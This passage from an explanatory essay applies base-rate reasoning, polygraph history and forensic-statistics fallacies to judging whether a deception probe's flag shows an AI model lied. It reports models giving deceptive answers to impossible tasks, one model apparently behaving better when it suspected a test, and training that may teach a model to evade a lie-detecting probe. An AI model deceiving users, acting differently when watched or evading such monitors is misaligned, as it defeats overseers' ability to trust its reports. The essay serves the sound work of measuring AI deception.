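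Some of the improvement is probably real, because it also shows up in tests that don't depend on reading the reasoning. In one of them, OpenAI gives the model a question that requires a web search, disables the search tool, and looks at whether the final answer admits this. Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra. On the other hand, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so it may have behaved better in the simulation than it would in real work. (Leaving out the tasks where either model showed such awareness made little difference. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour.)

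### Which statements belong in the count

The prior for the refund sentence depends on which other statements it is compared with, and even a perfect detector wouldn't settle that choice. This is the reference-class problem. The sentence is one of the assistant's statements, one of its false statements, and perhaps one of the false statements it made with the right answer available. The base rate of lies is different in each of these classes.

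Suppose the assistant makes 100,000 statements in a month, of which 2,000 are false. Of the false ones, 60 are lies and 1,940 are honest errors. In 150 of the false statements, the assistant had the correct terms in its instructions, and 50 of these were lies. Suppose also that the probe flags 73.2% of lies, 1% of true statements and, as in the earlier example, 30% of honest errors. (All these numbers are invented, apart from the probe's 73.2% and 1%.)

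| Reference class | Lies | Honest statements | Base rate | Probability of a lie after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 60 | 99,940 | 0.06% | 2.7% |
| False statements | 60 | 1,940 | 3% | 7.0% |
| False statements with the right answer in view | 50 | 100 | 33% | 55% |

All three answers are correct if nothing else is known about the statement. But both sides agree that the refund sentence was false, and the first row leaves that evidence out. If the logs show that the assistant's instructions included the 14-day terms, the second row leaves out evidence too.

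The false positive rate has to be measured on the same class of statements as the base rate. An investigator who combined the 33% base rate from the last row with the probe's 1% false positive rate on ordinary statements would report a 97% chance of a lie instead of 55%.

*SWE-DeceptionBench* nearly supplies a rate for the last row, because it separates deception from honest failure. Without added rewards or pressure, the seven models gave 419 deceptive answers to the impossible tasks and only 17 in which they had failed to notice the problem, so 96% of the bad answers were deceptive. But Liu and colleagues put the contradiction in the request itself, where a capable model could hardly miss it. An assistant with a long set of instructions and two versions of the refund terms has many more opportunities for an honest mistake. GPT-5.5 gave only three deceptive answers and one honest failure,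 which are too few to generalize from.

Narrower classes fit the case better but contain fewer examples. The investigator could go on to false statements about refunds, made before payment, to a hesitant customer, and would soon have a class with one member. A sensible place to stop is where a further detail no longer seems likely to change the rate much, or where too few cases remain to estimate it. The effect of pressure on GPT-5.5 suggests that whether a sale was at stake is worth including. (In a formal dispute, it may not be the investigator's job to choose the prior at all.)

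When the logs have too few examples, the investigator can produce more by replaying the conversation. They could cut the refund conversation off just before the false sentence, let the same model answer 1,000 times, and count how often it promises 30 days. They could then run another 1,000 replays in which the only change is that the customer is asking out of curiosity and isn't buying anything. If the model gave the wrong limit 12 times in the first set and twice in the second, about 10 of the 12 false answers would seem to depend on the sale. Those 10 might not all be lies, since a sales conversation could also confuse the model in some other way. But the comparison gives the investigator a rough starting point for the prior without relying on a lie detector.

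## What the polygraph's base-rate problem teaches

US government agencies faced the same base-rate problem when they used the polygraph to look for spies among their employees. A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating during questioning, and an examiner uses the charts to judge whether the person lied. Very few of the employees were spies, so most of the people who failed even a fairly accurate test would be innocent. Psychologists had worked out the general problem in the 1950s.

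### Doing better than the base rate

In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) proposed that a psychological test should, at minimum, lead to more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rate alone. If 1 patient in 1,000 has a condition, a clinician who never diagnoses it is right 99.9% of the time, so relying on a test that is right 95% of the time would lead to more errors. Meehl and Rosen found it hard or impossible to tell whether most published tests met this standard, because researchers almost never reported base rates. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had also noticed that colleagues tended to equate a test's true positive rate with its positive predictive value.

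If an investigator would otherwise treat every statement as honest, each correct flag from a deception probe corrects a wrong decision and each false alarm causes a new error. The probe therefore meets the standard only if more than half of its flags are correct. For the example probe, that happens when the base rate is above about 1.35%, the break-even point calculated earlier.

Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad. A security agency may think it far worse to miss a spy than to suspect a loyal employee, so it might reasonably use a test that fails that standard. But it then has to decide how many false accusations it will accept for each spy it catches.

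### Confirming a test with confessions

The psychologist David Lykken doubted the polygraph's published error rates. In *Science, Lies, and Controversy* (1991), he attacked the test that police examiners commonly used, which compares a suspect's reactions to two kinds of question. Relevant questions are about the crime, while control questions are about other misdeeds that most people would feel uneasy denying. If the suspect reacts more strongly to the relevant questions, the examiner concludes that the suspect is lying.

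Lykken objected that an accusation of murder may well disturb an innocent person more than a control question does. He gave the example of Floyd Fay, who reacted more strongly to "Did you shoot Fred?" than to a question about whether he had ever thought of hurting someone for revenge. The failed test helped convict Fay of murder, and he went free only after his lawyer found the real killers.

Lykken combined four studies of criminal suspects, in which 88% of the guilty and 47% of the innocent failed the polygraph. A failed test therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9, enough to raise a 50% prior probability of guilt to 65%.

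Lykken considered even the 88% too high. Three of the four studies used confessions to establish who was guilty, and police had obtained those confessions by interrogating suspects who had failed the polygraph. Other examiners then rescored the same charts without knowing the case. The guilty group contained nobody who had fooled the first examiner, so the 88% mostly measures how often two examiners agree.

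He illustrated the problem with results from a police examiner named Murray, who had tested 552 suspects and interrogated everyone who failed.

| Test result | Suspects | Confirmed correct | Confirmed wrong | Never confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 239 | 105 | 3 | 131 |
| Passed | 313 | 18 | 0 | 295 |

Murray concluded that he made only three errors in 552 tests. Lykken pointed out that a coin could have produced much the same record. Suppose half the suspects were guilty and the coin "failed" 43% of them at random. About 120 of the 239 who failed would be guilty, and if 105 of those confessed, every confession would seem to confirm the coin. The coin would also have cleared about 156 guilty suspects, but nobody would have interrogated them, so Murray would not have learned of those mistakes. He discovered his three errors only because he broke his routine and tested a second suspect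 after the first had failed. Murray's results therefore can't rule out that his tests were worthless, though they don't prove it either.

A company could make the same mistake by investigating only the conversations that its probe flags. The probe would have caught every lie the company confirmed, so the measured TPR would be 100% no matter how many lies the probe missed. The company also needs to look for lies in a random sample of unflagged statements. It can't rely on the model's confessions either, since some are false.

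### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening employees with the polygraph in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. It also commissioned a scientific review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). In the review's best-known example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and the test has an AUROC of 0.90, which is better than the committee expected of real polygraphs.

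The Council worked out the results at a low threshold, which it calls "suspicious" because many people fail, and a high one, which it calls "friendly". The first four rows of the table are the Council's counts, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
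| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| TPR | 80% | 20% |
| FPR | 16.0% | 0.39% |
| PPV | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| LR of failing | 5.0 | 51 |
| LR of passing | 0.24 | 0.80 |

A failed test is about ten times as strong a sign of spying at the high threshold as at the low one. But at the high threshold, 8 of the 10 spies pass, and 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal. Lowering the threshold catches six more spies, but 1,559 more loyal employees also fail, or about 260 for each additional spy.

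The test fails Meehl and Rosen's standard at both thresholds. It classifies 8,400 employees correctly at the low threshold and 9,953 at the high one, but an agency that assumed everyone was loyal would classify 9,990 correctly.

Passing at the high threshold is also weak evidence of innocence, since it lowers the probability that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Yet the National Research Council found that security officials widely believed an employee who passed was "cleared". The Council thought that three polygraph tests during Robert Hanssen's 15 years of spying inside the FBI would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage.

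Agencies seemed to be using high thresholds. The Department of Defense reported that 290 of 8,784 examinations, or 3.3%, produced significant reactions or substantive information. If the scores of liars and honest people follow two bell curves of equal width, as the Council's calculations assume, a test that flags 3.3% of honest people catches about half of the liars at an AUROC of 0.90 and about a quarter at 0.80.

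To summarize the cost of screening, the Council used a false positive index, which is the number of innocent people flagged for each liar caught:

false positive index = ((1 − p) × FPR) / (p × TPR) = 1 / (prior odds × LR)

In the example, the index is about 200 at the low threshold and 20 at the high one. The base rate affects it far more than anything else. The National Research Council calculated that, for a test that catches half the liars, raising the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts the index to about a third. Raising the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 divides it by about 1,000.

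### Known events and general screening

The Council objected to using the polygraph for screening, but not to every use of it. Police usually test people they already suspect, so the base rate of guilt is typically above 10%. Suppose the test has an AUROC of 0.80, catches half of the liars, and is given to suspects who each have a 50% chance of being guilty. A suspect who fails then has an 81% chance of being guilty. If an agency used the same test to screen employees at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an employee who failed would have a 0.4% chance of being guilty.

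Screening questions are also less specific than questions about a known event. An examiner investigating a known event can ask "Did you take the file home yesterday?", which has a clear answer. In screening, the examiner has no particular event to ask about, so has to ask something like whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. Two employees who committed the same minor lapse might interpret and react to that question differently. The Council therefore expected screening to be less accurate than questioning about a known event, in addition to having a worse base rate.

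The refund dispute is an investigation of a known event, while a sweep of all the assistant's traffic resembles screening. The investigator of the dispute therefore starts with a higher prior, but can't assume that the FPR stays the same. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people whom others believe guilty may react to a polygraph as liars do. The polygraph's FPR could be higher among suspects than among randomly chosen employees, and a probe's could likewise be higher for disputed false statements than for everyday chat.

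Evidence on either use was poor. The National Research Council committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of them about specific incidents. It found only one field study directly relevant to screening job applicants, and that study was flawed. Most laboratory studies used mock crimes, in which participants had little to lose by failing the test. In field studies, it was often unclear who had really lied, examiners sometimes knew the other evidence, and the test itself could affect how a case ended. The committee concluded that the studies almost certainly overstated accuracy. It found no good evidence for polygraph practitioners' argument that the studies understated accuracy because real stakes make lies easier to detect. It did accept that tests about specific incidents detect lies "well above chance, though well below perfection", a more favourable verdict than Lykken's.

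*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, a laboratory study, shows how excluding cases can affect a test's measured accuracy. The polygraph examiner correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty participants and 15 of 17 innocent ones, which gives a flag an LR of 7.5. But the researchers had excluded five of the original 39 examinations after the examiner noticed deep breathing and finger movements that looked like attempts to beat the test. Three of the five excluded participants were guilty, and counting them as misses would have lowered the TPR from 88% to 75%. An agency screening for spies can't exclude people who try to beat the test. The FPR is also uncertain, because with only 17 innocent participants its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5% to 36%.

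### The case for the polygraph

Supporters dispute the committee's view of the evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) reports that the American Polygraph Association cites 80 research projects with accuracies between 80% and 98%. Even the highest of these figures would be too low for general screening. If the test classified 98% of liars and 98% of honest people correctly, a failed test would have an LR of 49. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, only 4.7% of those who failed would be liars.

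Supporters have a better argument when they treat a failed test as the first of several checks. Doctors use mammograms this way, following up a suspicious result with a biopsy. At the Council's low threshold, the 1,606 people who fail include 8 spies, so the odds that any one of them is a spy are about 1 to 200. A second check would need an LR above 200 to make it more likely than not that a particular person was a spy. A detailed investigation might achieve that, but a second polygraph probably could not, and might well repeat the errors of the first. The Council knew of no quick follow-up test more accurate than the polygraph, which left only detailed and expensive investigations.

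The follow-up also has to happen. Lykken describes a Michigan man whose stepdaughter accused him of rape. When he failed a polygraph test, the police stopped checking her story, and he spent five years in prison before new evidence led prosecutors to drop the case. The National Research Council mentions a period when the Central Intelligence Agency had several hundred unresolved polygraph results, which left some officers in effect suspended for years.

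The polygraph can also be useful without being accurate. People sometimes admit to things during an examination, and the prospect of a test may deter others from spying. The National Research Council committee thought both effects likely but found little direct evidence of them. Both depend on people believing that the test works, and the committee had no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than an inert machine that people think is real. A deception probe can't deter a model from lying if the model has no information about the probe.

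### What the Department of Energy changed in 2006

In 2001 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to design a new polygraph programme that took the Council's review into account. In 2003 the department first proposed keeping its existing system. After criticism from senators and laboratory staff, it published its *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), which took effect on October 30, 2006 and ended the general screening of applicants and employees without a specific cause.

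The new rule kept the polygraph for five situations. The department could test someone if a security review had raised concerns about foreign ties, if another agency required the test for joint work or for a transfer, if the person had been selected at random, or if there was a specific incident to investigate. The rule also kept the ban on punishing employees or denying them access solely because of a test result. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–2007, compared with more than 20,000 under its earlier plan. The Code of Federal Regulations still listed the same five situations in August 2026.

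Testing fewer people reduces the number of false accusations, but it makes each failed test more reliable only if spies are more common among the people still tested. Selecting people because of concerns about foreign ties or a specific incident probably raises the base rate. Random selection does not, so an employee who fails a random test is as likely to be innocent as one who fails under general screening. The department defended random tests as a deterrent, citing the Council's remark that they probably deter people more than predictable tests do.

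### How the probe compares

The Council's arithmetic applies to any test, including a probe. The example probe does better than the Council's hypothetical polygraph, which would catch only about 30% of liars at the same 1% false positive rate. But at the Council's base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 93% of the probe's flags would still be wrong.

Probe results are clearly easier to repeat than polygraph results. Each polygraph examination is different, and the examiner's manner and expectations can affect the result. With stored activations, a second investigator can run the same probe on the refund sentence and get the same score. But repeating the score makes it no more likely to be correct. The Council similarly warns that quality control can make examiners agree more without making them more accurate. To learn something new, the investigator has to run a different kind of check, such as replaying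 the conversation without a sale at stake.

Researchers can also fix and publish the probe's threshold before anyone scores the disputed sentence. The Council found no written standards at any agency for using polygraph results in personnel decisions. A published threshold may still be wrong, as the one computed from single tokens was, but outsiders can find the error.

Large test sets are much easier to obtain for probes than for polygraphs. Certifying that a polygraph's false positive rate is below 0.39%, the rate at the Council's high threshold, would require testing about 770 honest people without a single false positive. Researchers can collect that many honest statements from a model in an afternoon, and tens of thousands if they need them for a rarer kind of lie. They still have to make sure that the statements are independent and resemble the disputed one.

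Polygraph and probe studies both have trouble establishing ground truth, and in one respect the problem is worse for probes. In a mock crime, researchers tell some participants to steal something, so the researchers know who is guilty, and the guilty participants know it too. Researchers testing a probe can establish that a model's statement is false, but they have to infer whether the model represented it as false. Asking a second judge doesn't settle the matter. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* criticizes polygraph researchers for counting an examiner's result as an error whenever a reviewer disagreed, because the reviewer's view is only another opinion about who lied. The same criticism applies when a language model supplies the labels for testing a probe.

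The gap between laboratory and field is at least as wide for probes. Researchers asked for most of the lies in probe tests, much like the mock crimes in polygraph studies. The 2025 probe did little better than chance on Cooney and colleagues' models that were trained to conceal something. If the refund sentence was a lie, it was unprompted, so a TPR measured on prompted lies may be far too high for this case.

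Finally, the subject of either test may adapt to it. Lykken describes how people can beat the polygraph by biting their tongue during the control questions, which makes their reactions to the relevant questions look weaker by comparison. The National Research Council feared that spies with the most training and resources would be the most likely to use such methods, so the TPR might be lowest for the people the test is meant to catch.

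Training can change the activations that a probe reads, much as biting one's tongue can change a polygraph reading. This may be why Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe did worse on models trained to lie than on those prompted to lie. If a developer penalizes a model for flags, the model can avoid the penalty by lying less or by lying in ways that the probe misses, and the flag rate falls in both cases. The refund investigator should therefore find out whether the company used this probe, or a similar one, to train the assistant.

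## The prosecutor's fallacy and its counterparts

Suppose the refund investigator writes, "The probe flags only 1% of honest statements, so we are 99% sure this was a lie." The 1% may be correct, but the 99% doesn't follow from it. This is the prosecutor's fallacy: treating the probability of a finding if the accused is innocent as the probability that the accused is innocent given the finding. In symbols, where the bar means "given", it confuses

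P(flag | honest) with P(honest | flag)

Both probabilities are calculated by dividing the same number of false alarms by different totals. In the earlier example with 1 lie in 1,000 statements, the false alarms were 1% of the honest statements but 93% of the flagged ones. An investigator who infers from the 1% that a flagged statement is 99% likely to be a lie is therefore wrong, because at that base rate the probability is only 7%.

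The fallacy can give the right answer by luck. Subtracting the FPR from one gives the correct probability that a flagged statement is a lie when the prior odds of a lie equal (1 − FPR)/TPR. For the example probe, that is 0.99/0.732, or a prior of about 57%. Anyone who reasons this way is in effect assuming that the statement was probably a lie before the probe scored it. With a prior of 80%, the correct answer is 99.7%, so the fallacy's answer of 99% is slightly too low.

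### The experiments behind the names

Thompson and Schumann (1987) named the fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. One of them had talked to an experienced deputy district attorney, who insisted that if 10% of people have the culprit's blood type, a defendant who shares it is 90% likely to be guilty. By the same reasoning, if all lawyers and one person in ten overall own a briefcase, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. If other evidence has made a suspect 20% likely to be guilty, the blood type match raises that to 71%.

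(The name is a little unfair. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) points out that defence lawyers have used the same reasoning to argue for innocence.)

Thompson and Schumann heard the opposite mistake from a criminal defence lawyer and called it the defense attorney's fallacy. The lawyer argues that if 1% of people have the culprit's blood type, then 10,000 people in a city of a million have it, so the defendant's match is irrelevant. This is wrong because hardly any of those 10,000 people are suspects. The blood type rules out 99% of the people who might have committed the crime, but not the defendant.

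Thompson and Schumann tested how common the two mistakes are by giving 144 undergraduates a description of a shop robbery by a man in a ski mask. Police had arrested a man of the right build near the shop and found the mask in a rubbish bin nearby. The students first estimated the probability of his guilt, at 25% on average. They then read that a hair in the mask was indistinguishable from the suspect's. Half were told that there was only a 2% chance of such a match if he was innocent. The other half were told that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

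| | Told "2% chance if innocent" | Told "2% of people, about 20,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Answered exactly 98% (prosecutor's fallacy) | 16 of 72 | 3 of 72 |
| Kept their first estimate (defence fallacy) | 6 of 72 | 12 of 72 |
| Average final estimate | 72% | 53% |

The two descriptions contain the same information about the hair, yet the first produced five times as many answers of exactly 98%. The difference in the second row could be due to chance. Most students made neither mistake but still gave the hair too little weight. Applying Bayes' rule to each student's own first estimate gives an average of 93%, but their actual average was 63%.

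In a second experiment, 73 students read about a murder in which the killer had left blood of a type found in 1 person in 100. A detective thought a neighbour with a bandage was 10% likely to be guilty, and then learned that the neighbour had this blood type. Each student read an argument for each fallacy. Fifty accepted the defence argument, 21 accepted the prosecution argument, and 16 saw that both were wrong. On average they thought the detective should now be 28% sure, but the correct figure is 92%.

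Even among the 37 students who had so far read only the prosecution argument, 18 gave the blood type no weight. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students may have sensed something wrong with the argument and rejected the evidence along with it. An investigator who overstates a probe result could provoke the same reaction. But the students worked alone and estimated probabilities, so the experiments don't show what a jury would decide after discussing the case.

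Thompson and Schumann expected the prosecutor's fallacy to do little harm when the matching characteristic is very rare, because the correct probability of guilt is then also close to 100%. This assumes that the suspect wasn't extremely unlikely to be guilty before the match. If a probe has a false positive rate of 0.1% and the usual TPR of 73.2%, only 42% of its flags are right at a base rate of 1 lie in 1,000, but the fallacy would put the figure at 99.9%.

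### Sally Clark

In November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had died just over a year apart at 11 and 8 weeks old. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden, unexplained natural deaths) in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. Understanding Uncertainty, a website about probability, calls the figure "both irrelevant and wrong".

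The figure of 1 in 73 million was wrong because it came from squaring 1 in 8,543, the estimated chance of a single cot death. Squaring is valid only if cot deaths in the same family are independent. The research behind the 1 in 8,543 estimate had found that about 1.5% of families with a cot death had had an earlier one, compared with 0.15% of other families. If a first death makes a second ten times as likely, the chance of both is about 1 in 7.3 million.

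Even if the 1 in 73 million figure had been correct, it would have been the chance that a family suffers two cot deaths, not the chance that Clark was innocent. Two babies had already died, so something very rare had happened, and a mother murdering two babies is also very rare. Suppose, using an invented number, that this happens in 1 family in 500 million. Two cot deaths would then be nearly seven times as likely as two murders. The medical evidence would still have to be considered, and neither number covers other possibilities, such as a death from infection.

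In *R v Clark* (2003), the Court of Appeal also objected to the 1 in 73 million figure because the jury had to reach a separate verdict on each death. If jurors decided that one death was not a cot death, the figure no longer had any bearing on the other. The court quashed both convictions, chiefly because the pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results suggesting that Harry might have died of an infection. It heard only brief argument about the statistics, but said they would in all probability have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal. The statistician Dawid (2004) writes that influential views on both sides of the case rested on dubious statistics.

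The refund investigator could repeat both of the mistakes made with the 1 in 73 million figure. Suppose the probe flags two of the assistant's sentences. The investigator might multiply 1% by 1% to get a 1 in 10,000 chance of two false alarms, then mistakenly report this as the chance that the assistant was honest. The multiplication also assumes that the false alarms are independent, but the two sentences share a topic and a style. If a false alarm on one raises the chance of a false alarm on the other to 20%, the probability of two false alarms is 1 in 500. If the probe always flags both sentences or neither, the second flag adds no evidence, and the LR of the pair stays at 73 instead of rising to about 5,400 (73.2²).

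### Doheny and Adams

The Court of Appeal had already dealt with the prosecutor's fallacy in 1996, when it decided two appeals about DNA evidence together in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*. At Alan Doheny's trial, an expert calculated that the chance of finding all the matching characteristics was about 1 in 40 million. The prosecution then asked how likely it was that the sample came from anyone other than Doheny, and the expert gave the same number. But that number measured only how rare the characteristics are. The probability that someone else left the sample also depends on how many other men could have left it and on the rest of the evidence.

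The court preferred to turn the rarity of a DNA profile into a number of people. In its example, 26 men in the United Kingdom have the matching profile. If nothing else is known, the defendant is one of 26 equally likely men, and the probability that he left the sample is just under 4%. A convincing alibi at the other end of England would lower it. But if he was near the scene, the court thought it "almost incredible" that another of the 26 had been there too, so a fairly weak additional link to the crime could be enough. For example, if other evidence makes the defendant 100 times as likely a source as each of the other 25 men, the probability rises to 100/125, or 80%.

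The court also recommended wording for the judge to use, which tells jurors that probably only four or five men in the area could have left the stain, and that the defendant is one of them. The jurors then have to decide, on all the evidence, whether they are sure the defendant left it or whether one of the others might have.

This works for DNA because exactly one man left the stain. An investigator with a probe can say how many honest statements it would flag, but doesn't know how many of the flagged statements are lies, and there could be none. The investigator also needs a base rate to get an equivalent of "one of 26".

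### "It flags thousands of honest statements a day"

The developer could answer the investigator with the defence fallacy: "The probe flags thousands of honest statements a day, so this flag means nothing." The premise may well be true. If the company's assistants make a million statements a day and 1 in 1,000 is a lie, the probe wrongly flags 9,990 honest ones.

The number of false alarms depends on traffic, though, which doesn't change how strongly a flag indicates a lie. If traffic doubled, false alarms and correct flags would both double, and a flag would still multiply the odds of a lie by 73. As calculated earlier, that gives a 6.8% probability of a lie from a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 89% from a prior of 1 in 10. The developer may still be right that the statement was probably honest, but only if the prior was low, regardless of the thousands of other flags.

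A flag would be no evidence of a lie only if the probe flagged lies and honest statements equally often, and in that case the absence of a flag would be no evidence of honesty. A developer who dismisses flags as meaningless therefore can't cite unflagged statements as evidence that the assistant is honest.

The developer would do better to dispute the likelihood ratio of 73, which compares a lie with an average honest statement. A ratio comparing a lie with an honest error could be as low as the 2.4 in the earlier invented example, which would make the flag weak evidence.

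### Flags that come from a sweep

How an investigator came to examine a statement can matter more than any property of the probe. Suppose the probe flags two statements. One comes from a sweep of a million statements, of which 1 in 1,000 are lies. The investigator examined the other because other evidence had already made it 30% likely to be a lie.

| | Found by the sweep | Already under suspicion |
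|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a lie | 0.1% | 30% |
| Prior odds | 1 to 999 | 3 to 7 |
| LR of the flag | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Posterior odds | 0.073 | 31.4 |
| Probability of a lie after the flag | 6.8% | 97% |

The flag is equally strong evidence in both columns. Only the sweep singled out the first statement, so its prior probability of being deceptive is that of an ordinary statement.

In principle, the other evidence can come before or after the flag without changing the result. Raising the probability of a lie from 0.1% to 30% takes evidence with an LR of about 428. Suppose the investigator looks for such evidence only after the sweep, and that it exists for 85.6% of lies and 0.2% of honest statements. The sweep flags 732 lies and 9,990 honest statements. About 627 of those lies and 20 of those honest statements have the evidence, so a flagged statement with it is again 97% likely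 to be a lie.

A flag can influence how people judge what they find next. Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, raise this problem for suspects found through their DNA. If police bring a matching man before the victim, and the victim then identifies him, the match may have made the identification less trustworthy. Likewise, someone who knows the probe score was high may read an ambiguous line in the refund logs as a lie. The company could avoid this by having someone who hasn't seen the score assess the logs.

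### The dispute over DNA databases

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether a DNA match is weaker evidence when it comes from a database search. Donnelly and Friedman distinguish a confirmation case, in which other evidence leads police to a man whose DNA then matches, from a trawl, in which police find him by searching the database. Suppose 1 person in 10 million has the DNA profile from a crime scene, and a search of 100,000 stored profiles produces exactly one match.

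According to Donnelly and Friedman, the National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) recommended multiplying the match probability by the number of people in the database. With 100,000 people, a probability of 1 in 10 million becomes 1 in 100. The committee, which was not the one that reviewed the polygraph, compared the search to tossing coins. Twenty fair coins all land heads about once in a million attempts, so seeing it happen would normally cast doubt on whether the coins are fair. But someone who repeats the experiment often enough will eventually see it happen with fair coins. The committee said it preferred to err in the defendant's favour when in doubt. A 1992 Council report had recommended a stricter rule, that courts hear only about matches at additional places in the DNA, tested after the search.

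Balding and Donnelly (1996) argue in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified* that a database search makes the match slightly stronger evidence, because it also rules out everyone else in the database. They imagine a database of every person on Earth. If exactly one person's profile matches, and the laboratory made no errors, that person must be the source. But the Council's reasoning would make the match worthless, because such a search is certain to find somebody. The Council's rule would also let a defence lawyer demand a search after an ordinary match, and then argue that finding nobody else had weakened the case.

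Much of the disagreement comes from two different claims. The Council's figure concerns whether the source is anyone in the database, while Balding and Donnelly's concerns whether it is this particular man. Balding and Donnelly show that if everyone in the database is equally likely to be the source beforehand, the LR for the first claim is smaller by a factor equal to the size of the database. But the prior for the first claim is larger by the same factor. Suppose that 10 million people, including everyone in the database, could have left the sample and were equally likely to have done so:

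| Claim | Prior odds | LR of a single match | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the database left the sample | 1 to 99 | 100 | 50.3% |
| The matching man left the sample | About 1 to 10 million | About 10.1 million | 50.3% |

The answers agree because the two claims are equivalent once everyone else in the database has been ruled out. If police had tested only this man, the probability would have been 50.0%, so the search made the evidence very slightly stronger. Combining the LR from one row with the prior from the other gives the wrong probability. An LR of 100 with the prior for one man gives 1 in 100,000, and an LR of 10.1 million with the prior for the whole database gives 99.999%.

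Balding and Donnelly have the better argument about what a court should hear, because the court is trying one man, not everyone in the database. They accept that the overall case against someone found by a search is often weaker, because there may be little other evidence, but that weakness should be accounted for in the prior.

Neither side was writing about AI, but both arguments apply to a probe. Under the Council's rule, the investigator would multiply the 1% FPR by the million statements in the sweep. The result, 10,000, is the number of false alarms to expect if every statement is honest, not a probability. A supporter of the rule would presumably conclude that finding a flag somewhere in the sweep is not evidence of deception.

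If the accusation were that the assistant had lied at some point, a flag would be weak evidence for it. Assuming the scores are independent, an assistant that never lied has a 63% chance of at least one flag even in a sweep of only 100 statements. An assistant that lied once has a 90% chance, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.4.

Balding and Donnelly would presumably answer that the customer is complaining about one particular sentence. A flag on that sentence has an LR of 73 whether the probe scored one statement or a million. The small bonus from ruling out other people disappears, however. Only one person left the DNA, so clearing others makes the suspect a likelier source, but the honesty of other statements doesn't make the refund sentence a likelier lie. (The rest of the sweep can still help the investigator to estimate the base rate.)

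### Counting the same evidence twice

Evidence used to set the prior must not be counted again alongside the flag. Suppose one in ten of the assistant's false statements about refunds is a lie, and the logs show that its instructions contained the correct 14-day terms, which raises the probability that this statement is a lie to 30%. The flag then raises it to 97%. If the investigator reports the 97% and adds that the assistant's instructions contained the correct terms, a reader may count the logs a second time and arrive at 99.2%. The chance of an honest mistake would then appear to be 0.8% instead of about 3%.

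An investigator can also count the same flag twice by rerunning the probe on the same stored activations. The second run is bound to repeat the first result, so its LR is 1 and the probability stays at the 6.8% that resulted from the sweep's flag. An investigator who takes 6.8% as a prior and multiplies the odds by 73 again will wrongly get 84%.

Partial overlap is harder to notice. The investigator may have raised the prior because a sale was at stake, while the probe may respond to the pressure of a sales conversation as well as to lying. The LR should then compare lies and honest statements made under the same pressure:

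LR = P(flag | lie, sale at stake) / P(flag | honest, sale at stake)

If the probe flags 80% of lies and 5% of honest statements in such conversations (both numbers are invented), the LR is 16, and a prior of 30% rises to 87% instead of 97%. Similarly, the LR for a second probe trained on the same examples has to come from statements that the first probe has already flagged, because the two will probably make many of the same mistakes.

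## Turning a probe score into a likelihood ratio

Suppose the refund sentence scored 3.5 on a probe with a threshold of 2.326. A sentence that scored 2.33 would get the same flag and the same LR of 73, although it is weaker evidence of a lie. An investigator who has the exact score can calculate an LR for that score instead.

### Dividing one curve by another

The investigator needs two collections of statements that played no part in training the probe. One contains known lies like the one alleged, and the other contains honest statements of the relevant kind, such as honest errors about contract terms. After running the probe on both, the investigator estimates how common each score is in each collection. This gives two curves, and the LR of a score is the height of one divided by the height of the other:

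LR(s) = density of score s among lies / density of score s among honest statements

Forensic scientists call this a score-based LR. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, contrasts it with a feature-based LR, which models the original measurements instead of a score. Vergeer studies glass fragments described by 18 chemical elements, and even those are hard to model well. A probe reads several thousand numbers per token, so a score-based LR is probably the only practical option for now. But a score loses information, such as whether the activations are unlike anything in either collection, in which case neither curve is reliable.

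Suppose the honest scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of lies follow one with mean 2.945 and the same spread. These invented curves reproduce the example probe, because 1% of honest statements and 73.2% of lies score above 2.326. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives a simple formula for the natural logarithm of the LR:

ln LR(s) = 2.945 × s − 2.945²/2 = 2.945s − 4.337

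| Score | Flagged? | Density among lies | Density among honest statements | LR | Probability of a lie from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.0052 | 0.399 | 0.013 | 0.1% |
| 1 | No | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 2 | No | 0.255 | 0.054 | 4.7 | 34% |
| 2.326 | At the threshold | 0.329 | 0.027 | 12 | 58% |
| 3.5 | Yes | 0.342 | 0.00087 | 390 | 98% |

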